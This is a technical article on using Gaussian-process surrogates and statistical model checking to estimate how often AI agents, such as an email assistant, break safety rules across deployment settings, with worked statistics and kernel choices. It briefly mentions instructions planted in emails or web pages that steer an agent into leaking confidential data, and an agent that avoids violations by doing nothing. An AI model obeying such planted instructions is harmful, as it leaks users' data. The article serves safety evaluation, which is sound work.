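# Gaussian-process surrogates for estimating how often AI agents violate a safety property across deployment settings

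## Statistical model checking and the cost of testing an agent in every setting

An AI agent is a program in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses and carries out actions such as opening files, calling tools and sending messages. Agents behave partly at random, so an agent may follow a safety rule on one attempt at a task and break it on the next. How often it breaks the rule depends on the conditions it works under, and a Gaussian-process surrogate estimates that dependence from a modest number of tests. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and stands in for tests nobody has run. The method grew out of statistical model checking, which runs a system many times to estimate the probability that it obeys a formal rule.

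A company's email assistant, for example, might read an employee's inbox, look up documents, draft replies and send mail on its own, but it must never send confidential data to an outside address. A *run* is one complete episode, from the employee's request to the assistant's last action. The rule about confidential data is a *safety property*, meaning that every finished run either keeps it or breaks it. Anyone who can write to the employee can try to make the assistant break the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction planted in an email can steer an agent through a series of tool calls that are harmful in combination, even though each looks ordinary.

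A *setting* x is a full description of the conditions of a run, written as a list of factor values. For the assistant, the factors might be the length of the email thread, the number of messages from strangers in the inbox, and the set of tools it can use. The *violation rate* v(x) is the probability that a run in setting x breaks the property, and v is the *violation function*. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti, 2014) defined the complementary satisfaction function, 1 − v(x). The *deployment distribution* w(x) gives how often each setting x occurs in real use.

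Statistical model checking works only for systems whose choices all have probabilities, a limit that Legay and Delahaye (2010) emphasize in *Statistical Model Checking*. A hostile sender who studies the assistant and adapts has no fixed probabilities. The assistant's violation rate under attack is therefore undefined until the evaluator specifies how the attacker behaves, for instance by having each run draw one email at random from a collection of attack emails.

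### From a rule to a yes or no

Model checkers write properties in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over the course of a run. The assistant's rule becomes

G ¬(external ∧ confidential)

where G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words: at no step does the assistant send a message that both goes outside the company and contains confidential data. Temporal logic can also express order. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) has an example from banking, under which an agent that sees a transaction above $10,000 must eventually file a report on it.

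A monitor then reads the record of each run and returns a yes or a no. This step is often difficult. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The record can also lack information the monitor needs. A log that lists recipients but omits attachments is useless for checking the assistant's rule, however well the formula is written.

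The monitor may also make random errors. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) deals with monitors that rely on a personal-data detector whose output is a probability. Suppose the true violation rate is v, and the monitor misses a share m of violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean runs. The observed rate then converges to (1 − m)v + f(1 − v). If v = 1%, m = 10% and f = 2%, this is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more runs will not remove the error. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing language-model agents, handles a random judge by treating the agent and judge as one random process. The statistics remain valid, but they describe how often the judge reports a violation.

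### How many runs one setting takes

Suppose the monitor finds k violations in n independent runs. The natural estimate of the rate p is k/n. Okamoto's bound, a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, limits the probability that this estimate misses p by ε or more to at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting that equal to a tolerated error probability δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the violation rate to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05) takes 738 runs. The formula holds whatever the true rate is and however the agent works inside, so it applies to a language model as well as to a queueing network. The runs must be independent, which they are not if the assistant carries memory from one run to the next.

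The number of runs required by the Hoeffding bound grows with the inverse square of the margin, so tightening the margin to ±1 point raises the count to 18,445. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, recommend the exact Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which needs 9,701 runs in the worst case for the same guarantee. They also warn that several popular shortcuts, including the textbook normal interval and the Wilson interval, miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows. The Hoeffding count becomes impractical for very small margins. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) calculates that a margin of one in a million at 99.9% confidence requires 3.8 trillion simulations.

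Safety violations are often rare, and a margin of five percentage points is little help when the rate is near 1%. If all n runs are clean, meaning none violates the property, a simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. An agent with violation rate p produces n clean runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. So 300 clean runs give an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

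An evaluator who only needs a verdict can often stop sooner. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, say an acceptable violation rate of 10% and an unacceptable one of 20%, by keeping a running score of the evidence for the worse one. Each violation adds ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 to the score and each clean run adds ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. In Bhardwaj's version for agents, the agent passes when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) and fails when it reaches ln((1 − β)/α), where α is the tolerated chance of failing a good agent and β that of passing a bad one. With α = 5% and β = 10%, these thresholds are −2.25 and 2.89, so an agent passes if its first 20 runs are clean and fails if its first five are violations. The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 10% or 20%, against roughly 100 for a fixed-length plan with the same error rates. Legay and Delahaye call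 the range between the two rates the indifference region, where either verdict counts as acceptable. The test doesn't estimate the rate, and an evaluator can't fix this by recomputing an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping once it looks narrow enough, because Budde and colleagues show that doing so breaks the interval's guarantee.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what she believes about the violation rate before testing. The prior is usually a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), because it is easy to update. After k violations in n runs, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n). *SReach* (2014), a checker for systems that mix continuous motion with random events, offers this estimate alongside the sequential test. With the flat prior Beta(1, 1), 300 clean runs give a mean of 0.33% and a 95% upper limit of about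 1%, which matches the rule of three. A team whose previous assistant leaked data in 8 of 100 runs might start from Beta(8, 92) instead, and its estimate after the same 300 clean runs would still be 2%. Whether that prior is sensible depends on how closely the new assistant resembles the old one. Similarity matters in much the same way when a Gaussian process uses runs in one setting to inform the estimate in another.

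### What a grid of settings costs

All of this applies to a single setting. Bortolussi and colleagues point out that classic statistical model checking handles only fixed parameter values, so estimating a whole function of the parameters means repeating the procedure at many points. If each of the email assistant's three factors has five levels, there are 5³ = 125 settings, and testing each one with 738 runs takes 92,250 runs in total.

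That figure is too low if all 125 intervals must be right at once, because a 95% guarantee for each setting separately allows about six of them to be wrong. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the simplest correction divides δ by 125, which raises the count to 1,704 runs per setting and 213,000 in total. The Clopper-Pearson interval reduces the number of runs, but only by about a quarter at this stricter confidence level. The number of factors affects the total much more than either adjustment. With six factors at five levels there are 15,625 settings, and the plain formula gives 11.5 million runs.

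Whether 92,250 runs is a lot depends on how long each run takes. For agents in simple simulated worlds, it is not a lot. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that applies statistical model checking to neural agents in any environment with the Gymnasium interface, a widely used standard for connecting agents to simulators. The tool only has to run the environment, whereas earlier tools needed a formal model of it. On a small grid world with moving obstacles, one of eight benchmarks, it collected at least 249,000 runs in about 45 minutes. At that speed, the 92,250 runs for the whole 125-setting grid would take about a quarter of an hour.

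The same benchmark shows why the choice of interval matters for safety. The agent never hit an obstacle, and the tool's default normal interval for the collision probability was [0.0; 0.0], with the estimate counting as settled after 1,000 runs. But a thousand clean runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.3%. (The agent also reached its goal in only 49% of runs, because it frequently stood still until time ran out. An agent that does nothing has an excellent violation rate.)

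Simulations run much more slowly when they call a language model. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, took a classic simulation of residential segregation, in which residents move house when too few neighbours resemble them, and let a language model make the neighbour comparison for just one resident. They analysed both versions with the statistical model checker MultiVeStA, using 20 simulations for each. The original took about 2 seconds in total, and the version with the language model took 8,917, since every simulation made 61 model calls of about 7.3 seconds each. Twenty simulations were enough because they were estimating an average with little variance, the share of contented residents. Estimating how often a yes-or-no outcome such as a violation occurs would still take the 738 runs. At 446 seconds per run, testing one setting would take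 nearly four days, and testing the whole grid would take about 476 days.

Running tests in parallel saves time but not money, and the cost per run varies enormously. Bhardwaj puts a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, at which the grid would cost between $460,000 and $1.4 million. But his own experiments on e-commerce, customer support and code generation, with five models, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or three cents each. At that price the grid costs under $3,000, and a company worried about its email assistant should perhaps just pay for the full grid. The case for a more sophisticated method depends on long, expensive runs, more than a handful of factors, or violations rare enough to need thousands of runs per setting.

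Bhardwaj's framework reduces the amount of testing mainly by getting more out of each run. It compares whole records of behaviour instead of only passes and fails, adjusts the number of runs to how much the agent varies, and reuses recorded runs for checks that need no new ones. Its sequential test, which can stop early, cut the number of runs by 78% across Bhardwaj's three scenarios. The framework can also return an inconclusive verdict. If the required success rate is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs is inconclusive, while 180 in 200 is a pass. The everyday version of these verdicts uses the Wilson interval, which Budde and colleagues class as unsound, so the stated error rates are approximate. Even with 78% fewer runs in each setting, the total still grows in proportion to the number of settings.

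### Learning a model of the agent instead

A yes-or-no result leaves out nearly everything that happened in a run. Another family of methods uses the intermediate steps to build a small model of the agent, and then checks the model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It counts how often one combination of facts follows another and turns the counts into a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In its household example, 31 of 184 recorded transitions out of the "stove off, in the kitchen" state led to "stove on", so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%. The chance of eventually reaching the unsafe state from state s, written h(s), is 1 at the unsafe state and 0 at any state from which the unsafe state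 can't be reached. At every other state, it equals the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. These are linear equations, and a standard model checker solves them.

Wang and colleagues use the result as an alarm during operation. Halting a household agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but also cut completed tasks from 59.38% to 10.42%. The chain is less reliable for measuring violation rates. They learned each chain from 30 runs, while their analysis of the driving scenarios calls for 185 to 1,016 runs to get within ±10 points at 95% confidence. That guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past, which is doubtful for a language model that conditions on its whole conversation. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a related design that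 keeps updating its model while the agent works, with a proof of concept on a program-repair agent. It also requires a developer to define the states by hand. A chain learned in one setting describes only that setting, so the problem of testing all 125 settings remains.

### Three quantities an evaluator may want

It helps to be clear about what all these runs are for, because the targets differ a great deal in difficulty.

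The average rate in deployment, Σ w(x)v(x), is the easiest to estimate. If the evaluator can draw settings at random from the deployment distribution, one fresh setting per run, each run is a yes-or-no sample of this average. 738 runs then estimate it to within 5 percentage points, no matter how many settings exist, without a grid or a surrogate. However, an average can hide settings that are rare but risky. A setting that makes up 1% of use and leads to a leak 60% of the time adds only 0.6 points to the average. The estimate also becomes outdated when people start using the assistant differently.

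An evaluator may therefore want to find the set of settings where the rate exceeds a limit c, or all x with v(x) > c. The company could then, for example, remove the assistant's sending tool whenever the inbox holds many messages from strangers. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) reports a closely related quantity for language models that generate plans, the fraction of inputs on which a property holds with at least a given probability. To find the set of settings above the limit, the evaluator should divide the runs unevenly among settings. If the limit is 5%, a few runs are enough to identify a setting with a rate of 40% as above it, but thousands of runs can fail to give a clear answer for a setting at 4.5%.

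An evaluator may also need the violation rate v(x) in a setting that nobody has tested, such as one a customer is about to switch on. Separate estimates for other settings don't help with this, however many runs they use. Finding no violations in threads of 10 and 30 messages implies nothing about threads of 20 unless the evaluator assumes that the violation rate changes gradually with length. A Gaussian process expresses that assumption as a probability distribution.

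## How a Gaussian process estimates a violation rate from a few runs

Suppose a company has tested its email assistant in 40 runs on threads of 10 messages and 40 runs on threads of 30. The assistant leaked confidential data in 2 of the short-thread runs (5%) and 10 of the long-thread runs (25%). A new customer has threads of 20 messages. Most people would guess that the leak rate for this customer is between those two rates. A Gaussian process also gives an estimate between them, but as a specific number with a margin of error.

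### The latent function and its link

The values of a Gaussian process follow normal distributions, so they can be any real number, whereas a violation rate lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore works with a latent function f, whose values have no limits, and converts it into a rate through a link function σ:

v(x) = σ(f(x))

The logistic link is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). With this link, f(x) is the log-odds of a violation, ln(v/(1 − v)), so f = 0 means a rate of 50%, f = −2 means 12% and f = −4.6 means 1%. The probit link uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Bortolussi and colleagues chose the probit for what they call smoothed model checking, a form of statistical model checking that uses a Gaussian process to estimate the probability for all parameter values at once.

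The logistic and probit links behave alike in the middle of the range but differ for rare violations. Under the logistic link, lowering f by one unit divides any small rate by about 2.7. Under the probit link, lowering f from −2 to −3 divides the rate by 17, and lowering it from −3 to −4 divides it by 43. Neal (1997) pointed out in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification* that a flexible enough latent function can produce the same rates through either link, so the choice only affects which rates count as likely before testing. He left open which link works better in typical cases.

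### The prior and its kernel

The Gaussian process is the prior on f. For any finite list of settings, the values of f there have a joint normal distribution. A mean function m(x) supplies the means, and a kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariances. The usual kernel for graded factors is the squared exponential,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the two settings, s² is the prior variance of f at any single setting, and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two settings can be and still inform each other.

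We rescale thread length so that 10 messages is 0 and 30 messages is 1, which puts the customer's 20 messages at 0.5. With ℓ = 1 (20 messages), the correlation between f at 10 messages and f at 20 is exp(−0.125) = 0.88. With ℓ = 0.25 (5 messages), it is exp(−2) = 0.14, and the correlation between f at 10 messages and f at 30 is practically zero.

Bortolussi, Sanguinetti and Silvetti (2018), in *Bayesian Statistical Parametric Verification and Synthesis by Machine Learning*, construct such a prior by giving each curve in a fixed set a random, normally distributed height and adding the curves up. The squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many bell-shaped curves, one centred at every point, and ℓ controls their width. The wider the curves, the more slowly their sum changes. The resulting functions are all smooth, which suits the stochastic models whose satisfaction functions Bortolussi,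 Milios and Sanguinetti proved to be smooth.

For the example, take m = −2 and s² = 1. Before any test, the evaluator's central estimate for every thread length is then 12%, with a 95% range from 1.9% to 49%. (Length scales from different papers need converting before anyone compares them. The 2014 paper writes the kernel without the 2 in the denominator, so its length scale of 1 is an ℓ of 0.71 here.)

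### Combining the prior with the runs

Given f(x), the number of violations k in n runs at setting x follows a binomial distribution with probability σ(f(x)). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the prior multiplied by one such binomial factor for each tested setting, then rescaled to total 1. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate each setting's rate separately first, so even a setting with a single run contributes a little information.

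The same model predicts the latent value f(x\*) at an untested setting x\*. Under the prior, f(x\*) and the latent values at the tested settings have a joint normal distribution. Conditioning on the runs updates the distribution of the values at the tested settings, and also that of f(x\*) because it is correlated with them. Integrating out the values at the tested settings then gives the distribution of f(x\*) alone.

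That integral has a closed form if the data are direct measurements of f with normal errors. Counts of violations aren't, but an old trick brings them close. The empirical logit of k violations in n runs, and its approximate error variance, are

y = ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

e = 1/(k + ½) + 1/(n − k + ½)

where the added halves keep y finite when there are no violations. With these in hand, the evaluator can use the standard equations of Gaussian-process regression, which Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive in the chapter *Regression*. The posterior mean and variance of f(x\*) are

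μ\* = m + **k**\*ᵀ (K + E)⁻¹ (**y** − m)

τ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) − **k**\*ᵀ (K + E)⁻¹ **k**\*

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, E is the diagonal matrix of error variances, and **k**\* holds the kernel values between x\* and each tested setting. The posterior mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between the measurements and their prior means. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on how strongly the tested settings correlate with x\* and how precise their measurements are.

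### The example in numbers

Two violations in 40 runs give y = −2.73 with error variance 0.43, and ten in 40 give y = −1.07 with error variance 0.13. (Ten violations locate the log-odds more precisely than two.) Against a prior mean of −2, the surprises are −0.73 and +0.93. With ℓ = 1 the equations give them weights of 0.37 and 0.58, so

μ\* = −2 + 0.37 × (−0.73) + 0.58 × 0.93 = −1.73

and the standard deviation τ\* is 0.40. The link turns −1.73 into a rate of 15.1%. Applying it to the ends of the latent interval, −1.73 ± 1.96 × 0.40, gives a 95% interval for the rate. With ℓ = 0.25 the weights drop to 0.09 and 0.12, and the estimate hardly moves from where it began.

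| At 20 messages | Prior alone | ℓ = 0.25 (5 messages) | ℓ = 1 (20 messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent mean | −2.00 | −1.96 | −1.73 |
| Latent standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Link applied to latent mean | 11.9% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| 95% interval for the rate | 1.9% to 49.0% | 2.0% to 49.3% | 7.5% to 27.9% |
| Mean rate | 15.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The last two columns use the same runs, so the difference between an interval of 7.5% to 28% and one of 2% to 49% comes entirely from the length scale, which the evaluator assumed. With ℓ = 1, the 80 runs at the two ends give the same precision as about 42 runs on 20-message threads would, compared with about a third of one run when ℓ = 0.25.

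Even if the company ran enough tests to know that the rates at 10 and 30 messages were exactly 5% and 25%, the interval at 20 messages would still depend heavily on ℓ. With ℓ = 1 it would shrink to between 8.6% and 15.7%, but with ℓ = 0.25 it would still run from 1.9% to 48%.

The last row of the table needs an explanation, because the mean rate is a different quantity from the link applied to the latent mean. The mean rate is the average of σ(f) over the whole posterior,

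E[v(x\*)] = ∫ σ(f) p(f | data) df

and the link is curved. Around f = −2, raising f by one unit adds about 15 percentage points to the rate, while lowering it by one unit takes away only about 7. Spreading the distribution of f symmetrically therefore pulls the average rate up. With ℓ = 0.25 the mean rate is about 16%, although the link gives 12% at the latent mean. With ℓ = 1 the spread is smaller and so is the gap, 15.8% against 15.1%.

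Both figures are valid. The 12% is the median, so the true rate is equally likely to lie above or below it. The 16% is the mean, which is the probability that the next run on a 20-message thread is a violation, and it is the figure to use in a deployment average. According to the chapter *Regression*, the best single guess depends on how errors are penalised. The mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. When underestimating is worse than overestimating, as it usually is with safety, the best guess is higher than both.

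### Why yes-or-no data need an approximation

The empirical logit is adequate for a worked example, but it works poorly for an agent that rarely misbehaves. Its error variance is 2.02 after 40 runs without a violation and still 2.00 after 300, because the term 1/(k + ½) equals 2 whenever k is zero. Taken alone, 300 clean runs would give a 95% upper limit of 1.7% with the empirical logit, compared with 1% under the rule of three. Such an agent will have no observed violations in many settings, so its evaluator should use the binomial likelihood directly.

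Multiplying a normal prior by a binomial likelihood does not give a normal posterior, so the integrals have no closed form. Neal drew samples from the exact posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows but is slow. Most software instead approximates the posterior with a normal distribution.

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti use expectation propagation. It replaces the binomial factor for each tested setting with a normal curve in f at that setting, and then improves these stand-ins one at a time:

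1. Take out the stand-in for setting i. What remains, the *cavity distribution*, describes f(xᵢ) on the strength of the prior and all the other settings.
2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true binomial likelihood for setting i. The result is the *tilted distribution*, which contains the real data for that setting but isn't normal.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the tilted distribution, which takes only a one-dimensional integral. Choose the new stand-in so that the cavity distribution times the stand-in has that same mean and variance. This is *moment matching*.
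4. Go on to the next setting, and repeat the cycle until nothing changes.

Suppose there is one setting with one run, and that run is a violation. The prior is f ~ N(0, 1) with a probit link, which makes every violation rate between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The cavity distribution is the prior. The tilted distribution is proportional to the normal density times Φ(f), and it has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. The stand-in that produces those moments is a normal curve with mean 1.77 and variance 2.14, so the violation acts as a very noisy measurement of f with a value of 1.77. The resulting mean violation rate is 66.8%, close to the exact answer of 66.7%, which is the mean of the Beta(2, 1) distribution obtained by updating a flat prior on one violation.

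Once the cycle converges, each tested setting has its own artificial measurement and error variance. These replace the empirical logits in the regression equations, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged.

The Laplace approximation, which *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) applied to this problem, is simpler. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature there. For the thread example at ℓ = 1, with the binomial likelihood and a logistic link, it gives 13.7% at 20 messages with an interval from 6.9% to 25%, a little below the figures from empirical logits. Because it relies on the shape at a single point, it can be inaccurate when the posterior is lopsided, since the peak can then be some way from the mean.

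Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a family of normal distributions, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It can't be computed directly because it depends on the unknown posterior, so the method instead maximises the evidence lower bound, which has the same solution. This bound is the average log-likelihood of the data under the candidate distribution minus the candidate's divergence from the prior.

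Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared these methods and several others against long Monte Carlo runs. In one example with two data points and opposite outcomes, the best possible normal approximation has a divergence of 0.118 from the true posterior. Expectation propagation also reached 0.118, compared with 0.161 for direct variational minimisation, 0.557 for Laplace and 3.546 for an older variational method that bounds each likelihood factor separately. They concluded that expectation propagation is almost always the method to choose unless computing time is very short. They noted that nobody had proved it always converges, but it did in all their experiments with likelihoods of this kind.

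### What the computation costs

Most of the computation is solving equations with the matrix K + E, which has a row and a column for every tested setting. The work grows with the cube of the number of settings. For 125 settings, the standard factorisation takes about 330,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second.

The amount of computation depends heavily on how the software stores the runs. *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of handling M runs at each of N settings. Entering the M outcomes as one binomial count makes the computation grow as N³, while entering every run as a separate observation makes it grow as (NM)³. With 40 runs per setting, the second way takes 64,000 times as much computation and uses the same information.

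Beyond a few thousand settings, the usual solution is *inducing points*. The evaluator chooses m locations in the space of settings, far fewer than the number tested, and fits a normal distribution to the latent values at those locations only. Predictions elsewhere then depend on the data only through these m values, and computation grows with the cube of m instead of the cube of the number of settings tested. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) places the inducing points on a regular grid. That works for two or three factors, but with six factors, a grid of five points per factor has 15,625 points, too many to keep the computation small. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues use at most 1,000 points, let the fitting procedure move them to where they are most useful, and process the data in small random batches.

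The size of the matrix is rarely the bottleneck for language-model agents. If a run costs between a few cents and several dollars, the budget will run out long before the matrix is large enough to be a problem. Inducing points are useful for simulated agents that produce thousands of runs a minute.

### Learning the length scale

Since the length scale had so much influence in the example, an evaluator would like the data to choose it. The standard tool is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data after averaging over all functions f that the prior allows. In the regression case its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

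ln p(**y**) = −½ (**y** − m)ᵀ (K + E)⁻¹ (**y** − m) − ½ ln |K + E|

*GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (Rasmussen, 2022) describes the first term as a measure of fit and the second as a penalty on complexity. Short length scales allow wiggly functions that fit almost anything, but they incur a larger penalty because they spread probability over so many possible data sets. The evaluator chooses ℓ, and usually s² as well, to maximize the sum.

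Choosing the length scale by marginal likelihood works well with enough data. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generated points from a process with length scale ℓ = 1 and a noise level of 0.1, then refitted them with ℓ fixed at two wrong values. With ℓ = 0.3, the fitted noise level fell to almost zero and the function bent sharply to pass through every point. With ℓ = 3, the noise level rose to 0.89 and the function became nearly flat. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true values. Violation counts have one advantage over these data, because the binomial distribution fixes the noise, so the fit can't adjust the noise level to compensate for a wrong length scale.

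With only two measurements, the thread example provides hardly any evidence about the length scale. For ℓ = 1 the fit term is −1.08 and the penalty −0.11, and for ℓ = 0.25 they are −0.58 and −0.24. The marginal likelihood is therefore only 1.5 times as high for the shorter length scale. Worse, it keeps rising as ℓ shrinks towards zero, because one measurement was below the prior mean and the other above it. Software that simply maximises the marginal likelihood would therefore treat neighbouring thread lengths as unrelated.

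Suppose instead that both lengths had produced 2 violations in 40 runs. The marginal likelihood would then keep rising as ℓ grows. The fitted process would treat the rate as the same for all lengths and give a range of 3% to 14% at 20 messages. But the data would be only 1.6 times as likely under a constant rate as under completely unrelated rates. With only two tested values of a factor, the estimate of its length scale can go to either extreme.

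Neal preferred to put a prior on the length scale as well and average the predictions over its posterior, rather than pick a single value. If an evaluator considers ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 0.25 equally plausible beforehand, averaging gives an interval from 2.5% to 44% for the 20-message threads. That is nearly as wide as the interval under ℓ = 0.25 alone, and it fairly reflects what 80 runs at two lengths can establish. Neal reported that averaging and maximising often give similar results but thought averaging might be more robust in elaborate models. The case for averaging is stronger than he suggested when runs are expensive and settings are few.

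With several graded factors, each can have its own length scale:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / 2ℓⱼ²)

Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, uses the term automatic relevance determination for fitting a separate length-scale ℓⱼ to each factor. A factor with a very long ℓⱼ has almost no effect on the correlation between settings, so the model pools runs across all its values. For example, if the violation rate depends on the number of messages from strangers but not on thread length, the fitted length-scale for thread length can be very long. Runs at every thread length then help estimate the effect of messages from strangers.

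Fitting a separate length scale to each factor can save many runs, but it is also where the method can go most badly wrong when runs are few. Rasmussen and Williams fitted 21 length scales to a robot arm using 44,484 training examples. An evaluator with six factors and 50 tested settings has far less data. If the maximisation returns a long length scale for a factor, the intervals along that factor become narrow everywhere, even at untested values. The intervals don't reflect how weak the evidence for ignoring the factor was. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues note more generally that the stated uncertainty depends heavily on the chosen prior and guarantees nothing by itself.

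### Factors without a natural distance

Many of the factors that matter for an agent are categorical, such as which tools it has or which model it runs on. Categories like "web browser" and "file search" have no natural numerical distance between them. A simple kernel for one such factor gives two settings a correlation of 1 if they share a category and a lower value ρ if they don't. The evaluator then has to combine the kernels for the different factors. As Neal explains, sums and products of valid kernels are both valid kernels, and they lead to quite different models.

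An additive kernel gives each factor its own share of the covariance:

k(x, x′) = s₀² + Σⱼ sⱼ² · [xⱼ = x′ⱼ]

where the bracket is 1 if the two settings agree on factor j and 0 if they don't. Two settings that have only one factor in common still inform each other through that factor. The product kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² Πⱼ ρⱼ^[xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ]

multiplies the correlation by ρⱼ for each factor on which the settings differ. With ρ = 0.5 throughout, two settings that differ on one factor out of six have a correlation of 0.5, and two that differ on five have a correlation of 0.03.

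The practical difference appears when the evaluator predicts an untested combination. Suppose the assistant may or may not have a web browser and may or may not have file search. The company has tested it with neither tool and with each tool alone, so thoroughly that it knows the violation rate to be exactly 1% in all three cases. Under the additive kernel, every function that the prior allows satisfies

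f(both) = f(browser) + f(files) − f(neither)

so the predicted rate with both tools is 1%, with no uncertainty at all. The product kernel with ρ = 0.5, and again m = −2 and s² = 1, gives 1.9% with an interval from 0.4% to 7.8%.

Additivity could fail in this case because a browser exposes the assistant to instructions planted on web pages, and file search gives it confidential information to leak. The two tools may be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. If the true rate with both were 30%, the additive model would miss it without any warning. The product model would miss it too, but its wider interval would at least show that the estimate for the combination is less certain. A few runs with both tools switched on are still needed, whichever kernel is used.

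On the other hand, additivity makes large problems manageable. With six factors of five categories each, the additive model describes every setting with 25 free numbers (a baseline and four differences per factor), and a few hundred well-spread runs can provide some information about each. The product kernel allows a separate value at every setting, so a model that uses it must estimate most of those values from runs at similar settings.

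### Additive logistic regression as a special case

The additive model may look familiar. In an ordinary additive logistic model, each factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a violation:

f(x) = α + Σⱼ βⱼ(xⱼ)

where βⱼ(c) is the effect of category c of factor j. Give α and all the βs independent normal priors with mean zero, variance s₀² for α and variance sⱼ² for the effects of factor j. Each f(x) is then a sum of normal variables, so the values of f at any finite set of settings are jointly normal, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). The baseline α appears in both and contributes s₀². Factor j contributes sⱼ² if the two settings share a category, since both sums then contain the same βⱼ(c), and otherwise nothing, since they contain different, independent effects. That is the additive kernel exactly.

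The same argument works for a graded factor with a linear effect. A slope with prior variance sⱼ² contributes sⱼ² xⱼ x′ⱼ to the kernel, as Neal shows for linear regression before adding a logistic link. Linear and squared exponential kernels give different predictions beyond the tested range. For threads of 100 messages, the linear model extends the trend it fitted between 10 and 30 messages, with uncertainty that grows with distance. The squared exponential process returns to its prior, which in the example is 12% with an interval from 1.9% to 49%, no matter how steeply the rate was rising at 30 messages.

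An evaluator who fits a logistic regression with normal priors on its coefficients is already using a Gaussian process, with a kernel that rules out interactions between factors. The evaluator still has to decide how much interaction to allow. Adding a product kernel to the additive one gives the model f = additive part + remainder, where the prior variance of the remainder controls how far the effect of a combination of factors can depart from the sum of their separate effects. If that variance is zero, the model is the logistic regression again. The evaluator can use the marginal likelihood to estimate the variance from the runs. But, as with length scales, if few of the tested settings combine the factors in new ways, the runs contain almost no information about the variance, and the result depends on the evaluator's assumption.

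## Theory: when the violation rate must vary smoothly with the setting

A Gaussian process can use runs in one setting to help estimate the violation rate in another only if the rate doesn't change too abruptly between them. Bortolussi and colleagues proved in 2014 that the violation rate varies smoothly with the setting for continuous-time Markov chains, which are systems that jump between states at random moments and at rates that depend only on the present state. A standard example is an epidemic model, whose state is the number of healthy, infected and recovered people and whose parameters are an infection rate and a recovery rate.

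### The smoothness theorem

The satisfaction and violation functions are infinitely differentiable in a chain's parameters θ if θ ranges over a closed and bounded region, a monitor can always decide the property by some fixed time, and the transition rates depend smoothly on θ and polynomially on the state.

The proof rests on a simple observation. A run is a list of transitions and their times, and whether that list breaks the property has nothing to do with θ. An epidemic that died out on day 110 died out on day 110 whatever the infection rate was. When θ moves, the set A of violating runs therefore stays where it is, and only the probability of each run changes:

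v(θ) = ∫_A p_θ(r) dr

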